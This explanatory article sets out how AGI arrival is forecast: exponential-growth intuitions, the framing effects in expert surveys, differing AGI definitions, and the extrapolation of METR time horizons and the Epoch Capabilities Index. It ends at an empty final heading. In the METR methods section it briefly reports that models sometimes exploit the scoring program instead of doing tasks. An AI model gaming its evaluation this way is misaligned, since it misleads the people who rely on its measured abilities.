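# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence

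## What a forecast of AGI is, and why exponential growth misleads

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across nearly all cognitive work. By most definitions, nobody has built it yet. A forecast of AGI is an estimate of when somebody will. Forecasters rely heavily on measurements of past progress because several have risen at a fairly steady pace for years.

Because measured progress is steady, someone who follows the measurements can often predict roughly how capable the best AI systems will be in a year, but usually not which famous problem AI will solve next or in what year AGI will arrive.

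### Trends and milestones

A trend is the change over time in a measured quantity, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete. A milestone is an achievement that either has or has not happened by a given date. AGI is a milestone, but nearly all the evidence about it comes from trends, so forecasters have to infer a date from them.

Even people who follow the field closely get this wrong. Benjamin Todd admits to one such miss in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide updated in October 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with the risks of AI. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, roughly four years ahead of his forecast, the best models had saturated the test, meaning they scored too high for it to tell strong models apart.

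Part of the trouble is that many achievements require a long series of steps to go right. Finding and booking a suitable hotel online takes tens of steps. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 in a row only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. That nine-point gain in reliability per step turns hotel booking from a novelty into something a person might pay for. An observer who counted only successful bookings would see little progress for a long time, then a jump.

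It is also hard to know in advance which achievements to watch. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* reproduces a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng set out what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, the first things people in 2025 associated with AI. A forecaster who extended each row would therefore have missed most of what happened next.

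### A forecast is a spread of dates

Nobody can know the year AGI will arrive, so a useful forecast spreads probability over many years. Todd very roughly gives 40% to AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years, 30% to it arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades that look fairly normal. These estimates assume no major pause in AI development.

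If, for simplicity, we spread the first 40% evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the next 30% evenly over the six years from 2030 to 2035, each of the first three years has a probability of about 13% and each of the next six has 5%. The mode, or most likely date, is somewhere in 2027–2029. The median, the date before which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, is the end of 2031, because 40% plus two years at 5% each makes 50%.

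So two people could quote 2028, the mode, and 2031, the median, from the same forecast and both be right. The mode is earlier because a long tail of late dates makes the median later without making any one late year likely. If 2029 ends without AGI, that won't prove the forecast wrong, because it gave that outcome a 60% chance.

The width of the spread matters as much as the median. Todd warns that these percentages can easily shift by 25 points depending on the day. If 25 points moved from the fast scenario to the last group, only 45% of the probability would fall before 2036, and the median would move from 2031 to some time after 2035.

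### The arithmetic of doubling

Many of the trends behind these forecasts are exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the easiest way to describe such growth is by its doubling time. If the quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after 14 months, and 1,024 after ten doublings, at 70 months. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends the rule of thumb that ten doublings make a thousandfold increase. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the doubling time, so a quantity growing by 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

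The formula also gives the time a quantity will take to reach a target, which is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten.

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Researchers therefore usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂N(t) = log₂N₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a straight line means a fixed doubling time and a steeper line means a shorter one. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain a well-known graph from the research group METR, in which the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about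 every seven months.

### A pond, a genome and a lake

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) retells an old French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size each day and will cover a pond completely in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which doesn't happen until day 29. The lily covers about 3% of the pond on day 25 and less than 0.1% on day 20, so it is barely visible for the first two-thirds of the month.

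Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, likes to make the same point with the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the whole of human DNA within 15 years. In Kurzweil's telling, the project started with 0.01% of the genome and had reached only 1% about halfway through, which sceptics took as proof of failure. But he says the amount of genetic data was doubling every year, and 1% is less than seven doublings from 100%. The project finished around 2003. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, and so is going from 1% to 100%, so both stages took the same number of doublings.

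The journalist Kevin Drum illustrated exponential growth with Lake Michigan in a 2013 *Mother Jones* article, and the forum post *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology* quotes the passage in full. In his example, the lake is empty in 1940. Someone adds one fluid ounce of water, then doubles the amount added every 18 months. The lake's volume in fluid ounces represents the computing power of a human brain, according to Marketplace's *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (2013). In Drum's account the lake is full by 2025, so one can calculate the share filled at each earlier date from the number of doublings left.

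| Year | Doublings still to come | Share of the lake filled | What Drum describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 37 | about a hundred-billionth | a suburban swimming pool |
| 2000 | about 17 | about 0.001% | perhaps a slight sheen on the lake floor |
| 2010 | 10 | about 0.1% | a few inches here and there |
| 2020 | about 3 | about 10% | 40 feet of water |
| 2025 | 0 | 100% | a full lake |

By 2010, 70 of the job's 85 years have passed, and to someone watching from the shore it would seem sensible to call it hopeless.

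### How badly people misjudge it

Psychologists have measured this error. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's classic 1975 experiment, people looked at a growing series of numbers and guessed intuitively how it would continue. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) describes the result with a formula. Where the true series multiplies by e^b each year (e is about 2.718, and b sets the speed of growth), people extend it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb). For most people β was only about 0.2, meaning they accounted for about a fifth of the growth rate. When they saw a graph instead of numbers, β fell to about 0.04.

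If an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975 and keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. A person with a β of 0.2, and with α (which varied a good deal between people) set to 1, will guess about 400, which is too low by a factor of 55. The index doubles roughly every eight months, a little more slowly than METR's measure of AI task length.

How growth is presented affects how well people forecast it. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series instead, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which falls to 3 after five more years. The best quarter of the students now got the answers about right, and the typical β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. Their explanation is that most of the drop in a falling series has already happened in the numbers shown, and that zero limits how far off a guess can be. AI progress can also be presented as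 a falling series. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has dropped tenfold every two years.

People also estimate exponential growth better when given a doubling time, but their guesses are still too low. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people how many cases a disease would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. The correct answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among people told that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

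People made the same mistake during a real epidemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which researchers asked people in March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. The averaged answers formed very nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%, even though people were recalling recent days rather than predicting future ones.

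Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, applied the comparison to AI in an essay of 27 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he argued that talk of stalled AI progress resembled the early weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept discounting the outbreak even though the trend had already made its scale clear. Todd also compares the present with February 2020.

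The comparison is partly fair. AI's current inability to do most jobs is weak evidence that it will not do them soon, just as a few inches of water in 2010 was weak evidence about the water level in 2025. But epidemiologists in February 2020 knew why cases were doubling and roughly how many people the virus could infect. Nobody has an equally good account of why AI measurements double, or of how far they can go. People who lower their guesses may also be drawing on experience, since many exponential trends in ordinary life eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve.

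### What the pond, the genome and the lake leave out

All three stories have a known finish line, a constant doubling time and no ceiling before the end. AGI may have none of these.

Uncertainty about what is needed to reach AGI is the lesser problem if it is only about the amount. If Lake Michigan were ten times larger, filling it in Drum's example would take about 3.3 more doublings, or five years on top of the original 85. A lake a thousand times larger would add 15 years. This helps anyone who forecasts AGI from an exponential trend, because a large error in the amount needed becomes a modest error in the date.

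The argument from exponential growth works only if more of the same quantity is eventually enough to reach the goal. Kurzweil concedes that the complete genome was just the beginning of the more daunting job of understanding it, and further sequencing alone would not have achieved that. Drum's own date for machines as smart as people was 2040, fifteen years after the lake in his analogy is full. Similarly, self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected to go from impressive demonstrations to ordinary service.

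Measuring capability is also difficult. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a graph) points out that "doubling" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius, for example, is not twice as hot as one degree. Ounces of water and minutes of work have a true zero, but AI capability in general has no such scale. A forecaster therefore has to pick a stand-in, such as task length, and argue separately that it tracks AGI.

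The doubling time in METR's measure has not stayed constant. According to 80,000 Hours, task length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Ten doublings take nearly six years at the old pace and a little over three at the new one. Small changes of pace make a large difference over many doublings. In the disease scenario from *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, slowing growth from 26% a day to 9% leaves about 13,000 cases after 30 days instead of a million. People are even worse at judging the effect of this slowdown than at judging growth itself. Of those who heard doubling times, 87% got it wrong, as did 94% of those who heard growth rates.

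Exponential growth can also run into physical limits, and AI could run short of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already take up around half of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity, so one more doubling would use roughly all of it. Growth will then depend on how fast the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can build new factories, and 80,000 Hours thinks the computing power available for training AI might grow by only about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five. Enough revenue from AI could pay for a way around some of these limits, and AI that does its own research might need less computing power. But if neither happens by about 2028–2032, Todd expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall, which is why the most likely date in that forecast comes before the median.

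## Stating exactly what is being forecast

A forecaster has to decide what counts as AGI before weighing any evidence. That choice can move the forecast date by decades, as an October 2023 survey of AI researchers inadvertently showed.

### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey and randomly assigned respondents different questions. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

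The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all, or nearly all, occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people answering the one about occupations. Earlier rounds had similar gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

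Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. They note that people asked the occupation question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them focus on the jobs hardest to automate. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests that the word "automation" made people think of machines actually replacing workers, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

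Even with identical wording, the forecast date depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. On the task question, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second.

Anyone citing the survey can therefore choose between dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2047 as a key finding, though it also warns about framing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* is a reanalysis that pools the two questions. In it, the median expert gives only a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 with almost the same questions. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, published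 before the results, AI Impacts keeps the different versions because the answers are so sensitive to them.

People can also be too insensitive to wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, argues that less demanding definitions should give earlier dates. That survey asked about every task and got 2061. But Convergence Analysis lists a 2018 survey that asked about 99% of paid tasks and got a later date, 2068, and a 2019 survey that asked about 90% of economically relevant tasks and got 2060, only a year earlier. Different people answered each survey, so the comparison is loose, but many respondents may have had a general picture of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the percentage. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to study a definition.

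### The definitions in use

Regular forecasters have more time, and their questions are more detailed. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a well-known question about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a prediction market, gives the criteria in full. One unified system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert questioning by text, images and audio fails to unmask it as a machine
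- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

An AI that could do every office job would not qualify until it could also use a robot to assemble the model car. A system might also pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that it is. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which its forecasters in late October 2026 expected about three years sooner.

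The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page shortens this to beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a different event, because it requires the AI to beat the best person in a field rather than someone at the 90th percentile, and it omits the cost limit.

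LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The overall chance is therefore roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the word AGI and predicts a series of narrower events. One is the arrival of an Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it and let all its human software engineers go. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because it compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company could prefer the AI but still do best with both,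 and so keep all its staff.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later stages. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

| Event | Work covered | Compared with | Cost limit | Who decides |
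|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI system (Metaculus) | Four tests, one of them physical | Set scores, and people in the Turing test | None | A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a committee of three |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of tasks in every desk-based occupation | 90th-percentile professionals in 2025 | Five times human labour | A majority of the panel |
| All tasks (AI Impacts survey) | Everything, including physical work | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Nobody named |
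| Automated Coder | Coding at a leading AI company | The company's engineers without AI | None stated | The company's hypothetical choice |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | The world's best researchers without AI | None stated | The company's hypothetical choice |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts | None stated | Nobody named |

Comparing the definitions helps separate disagreements about words from disagreements about AI. Someone could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and LEAP's AGI much later, because an AI could be skilled at AI research without being skilled at law or accounting. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI. The cost limit and the need for a commercial release might explain a few years of the gap between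 the two forecasts, but hardly decades. Most of the gap must come from different views of how fast AI is improving, or from news in the six months between the forecasts.

### A forecast that nobody can grade

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its latest list of forecasts, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), with "AGI 2027," which it does not define. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the other eight forecasts on the list are about events that will or will not happen, such as a US state passing a particular kind of law. Without a definition, one person will be able to say at the end of 2027 that AGI has arrived and another that it is far off, and neither will be provably wrong.

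The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts every year and has had trouble grading a vague one. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would "dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing", and later awarded itself a partial success with the comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". In 2025 it made a more specific forecast, that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made through AI agents and that spending on AI agent advertising would hit $5 billion. Neither figure was established, so the forecast counted as a miss, but readers learned that AI shopping was still small.

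Lee allows that it might be honest to leave AGI undefined, because the choice of definition largely determines the answer. That seems a better reason to publish the definition, since readers will otherwise supply their own. In a 2023 survey of the American public described by Convergence Analysis, the median estimate was two years until AGI and five years until human-level AI, so many respondents evidently took AGI to mean something less than human-level AI.

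### Turning "AGI by 2030" into a question

A question that people can settle needs to specify the tasks, the people to compare the AI with, how often it must succeed, what it may cost, whether ability is enough or people must actually be using it, who judges, and by when. "AGI by 2030" specifies only the last of these, and not very well, because "by 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Here is one way to fill in the rest:

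*Will a single AI system on public sale by 31 December 2030 succeed at 90% or more of 1,000 desk-work tasks, which a panel of three named experts has picked at random from 50 occupations and kept secret? To succeed at a task, the system must match the work of a median professional in that occupation in 2025, at no more than the professional's pay for the same work. Assessors who do not know which work is the AI's will compare the two, and the panel will announce the result by 30 June 2031. If nobody has run the test by then, the answer is no.*

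Each choice is open to argument. A forecaster who cares about unemployment might ask about the AI's use instead of its ability. One who cares about scientific progress might compare the AI with the best researchers and allow a much higher cost. The question needs its final sentence because a missing test would otherwise leave the forecast open forever.

Suppose that at the end of 2030 the best system succeeds at 93% of the tasks for a tenth of the human cost, but employers have handed over only a fifth of their desk work to AI and no robot can wire a house. On the reading above, AGI arrived by 2030. Someone who agrees on all these facts could reasonably say it did not, because they take "AGI by 2030" to mean that machines would be doing most of the economy's paid work by then. OpenAI's charter would not settle the disagreement. It defines AGI, as METR quotes it, as "highly autonomous systems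 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify whether wiring houses counts or whether "most" refers to hours or wages.

A forecast can depend heavily on how the event is defined. The blog Astral Codex Ten presented a set of forecasting questions for 2026, including one about an AI song reaching the top 20. A reader who had not yet seen the rules commented that their estimates ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on how the judges would define an AI song.

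Precise rules can make a question differ from what people wanted to know. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. The answer was clearly no, but either answer would only have shown what the company announced, not whether GPT-5 was AGI. A sharp threshold can also mislead. A system that scored 88% in the test above would fail, though an employer might hardly notice the difference between it and one that scored 93%. Asking about several thresholds, say 50%, 90% and 99%, makes a forecast much less dependent on any one of them.

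Another solution is to let trusted people decide. One forecasting tournament asked for the chance that "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists" by various dates. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI. LEAP relies on a majority of its panel. Human judges can disregard a system that passes the tests on a technicality, but the forecast is then partly about the judges, which is easy to forget when reporting it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report and the forum post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected that answers about what fellow panellists would say were not the same as plain probabilities.

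### Claims that AGI is already here

On 14 January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published a report called "2026: This Is AGI". According to the newsletter *The Arrival*, Sequoia argued that AGI already exists for all practical purposes, because AI agents can write and debug software and carry out long tasks without human help. This definition is based on what AI is useful for, and doesn't require AI to beat any particular group of people or to cover every kind of desk job. Under LEAP's definition, excellent coding would meet the requirement for one group of occupations, and all the others would still have to be tested.

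Under the loosest definitions, AGI arrived years ago. METR describes a scale that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Its lowest level, "Emerging AGI", means matching unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, and Google DeepMind put the chatbots of the day at that level. A person can therefore say without contradiction that AGI has existed since 2023 under this definition, and agree with LEAP's experts that it is probably decades away under a stricter one.

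METR also mentions definitions based on economic results, such as AI that generates $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that fairly easily. But a company might earn that much from a system that does only a few things very well, and if several companies built AI that could do everything, competition might keep any of them from earning it.

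## Extending a measured trend

Once a forecaster has defined the event, the easiest evidence to use is a quantity that has grown steadily, because anyone can extend its line on a graph. AGI forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon, which measures task length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Neither measures AGI, but both have risen steadily enough that someone extending the lines around the end of 2025 could have predicted the time horizon of late 2026 to within a factor of about two.

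### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks,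 METR has too few usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts each task six times, with the same instructions and the same automatic scoring. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating because models sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the work.

METR next fits a curve for each model to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

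ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Raising α raises the chance of success at every task length, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of success at four-hour tasks and a β of about 0.69, which means its odds halve whenever the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
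|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of under two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

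Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an AI system can work alone. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its success rate varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares AI with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers,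 and someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

### How the doubling time has changed

METR first reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, for models released since 2019. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found nearly the same pace over the whole period, but a much faster pace in recent years.

METR published another update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra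 can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (40 hours), and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

| METR's estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196.5 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 88.6 days (2.9 months) |
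| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months |

Part of the change comes from the tasks. METR measured mostly the same models with both sets, but the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 with the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, so it is not clear evidence of a further speed-up either. A forecaster can reasonably treat four months as the recent doubling time and seven months as the long-run one, while leaving open whether the faster pace will last.

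### One scale for many tests

METR has to build and time its own tasks. The ECI instead reuses existing tests, known as benchmarks. Any one benchmark soon saturates, as FrontierMath did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how Epoch AI joins many of them together. Their statistical model gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

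score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is two units higher than model A's. Model B scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above model B's capability. If model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability is three units above model A's, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

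Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published ECI uses the same kind of scale, stretched so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number hides some differences. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that used images. But the scores do track METR's results fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that

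time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By this formula, 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months. That agrees with METR's recent pace. It is only partly independent support, since Ho and colleagues used METR's data to fit the formula.

### From a work week to a work year

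A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times the November 2026 reading of about 40 hours. The horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach a work year, which takes about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about 40 months at seven.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
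| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

Raising the target tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster pace. Keeping the work-year target but using the slower pace adds 19 months, the same delay as raising the target about 40-fold at the faster pace. So forecasters should spend more effort estimating the doubling time than deciding whether the right target is one work year or three.

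Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a similarly modest effect on the forecast date, if the ratio between the two horizons stays constant. In the example above, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the stricter requirement would add two doublings, or about seven months at the faster pace. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives a range of dates for this kind of calculation. It picks models at random from METR's data 10,000 times, fits a line each time and records when each line reaches a work week, a work month and a work year. The range shows how much the dates depend on which models are in the data. It does not account for errors in the tasks and cannot account for a change in the trend.

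The trend could slow if computing power grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If they are right, halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the horizon's growth rate and move the work-year date from mid-2028 to early 2030. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Their calculation assumes that AI does not improve its own software fast enough to make up for the shortage.

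A slowdown is hard to predict from past measurements. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and METR says small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

The horizon could also rise much faster than the table suggests. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can split a month-long software project much more easily than the fixing of one small bug. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to finish a project of any length, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing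 a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But the possibility makes the lower rows of the table less certain than the top one, even if the line stays straight until AI can reliably handle 80-hour tasks.

### How the extrapolations did in 2026

The past year offers a test. In January 2026 METR's leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out in late November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three doubling times, and extending each for a year from that release gives:

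- 19 hours, using the pace since 2019
- 37 hours, using the pace since 2023
- 93 hours, using the pace since 2024

A year later, METR measured about 40 hours. It had changed its tasks again by then, so the near-perfect match with the second figure is partly luck. Even the least accurate of the three figures was off by a factor of only about 2.3.

Extrapolating the ECI would also have given an accurate forecast. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a capability score of 2.65. Adding 0.55 units a year gives about 3.34 in November 2026, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to a time horizon of 38 hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, forecast that AI would handle week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend held, and as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration continued; the earlier date was right for METR's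 tasks.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, publicly predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, and a little under two doublings a year would bring that to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the figure to 24 because the pace might have increased.

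In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The January forecast now looks too low and the March guess too high. Starting from 40 hours in late November, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 50 hours at the end of December, just above the top of Cotra's January range and about half the March guess. The January forecast relied too much on the long-run pace, which was already out of date. The March guess may have relied too much on one high reading, which would have carried that reading's error into the forecast. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 at the pace since 2023 gives about eight hours at the release of Opus 4.6, so the 12-hour reading was high but well within the measurement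 error.

Cotra had other evidence in March, including AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, though their instructions are unusually precise.

Some trends fail much sooner, and even a steady one can fail at the next measurement. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on the length of task that models can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon might exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

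### What measurement errors do to the dates

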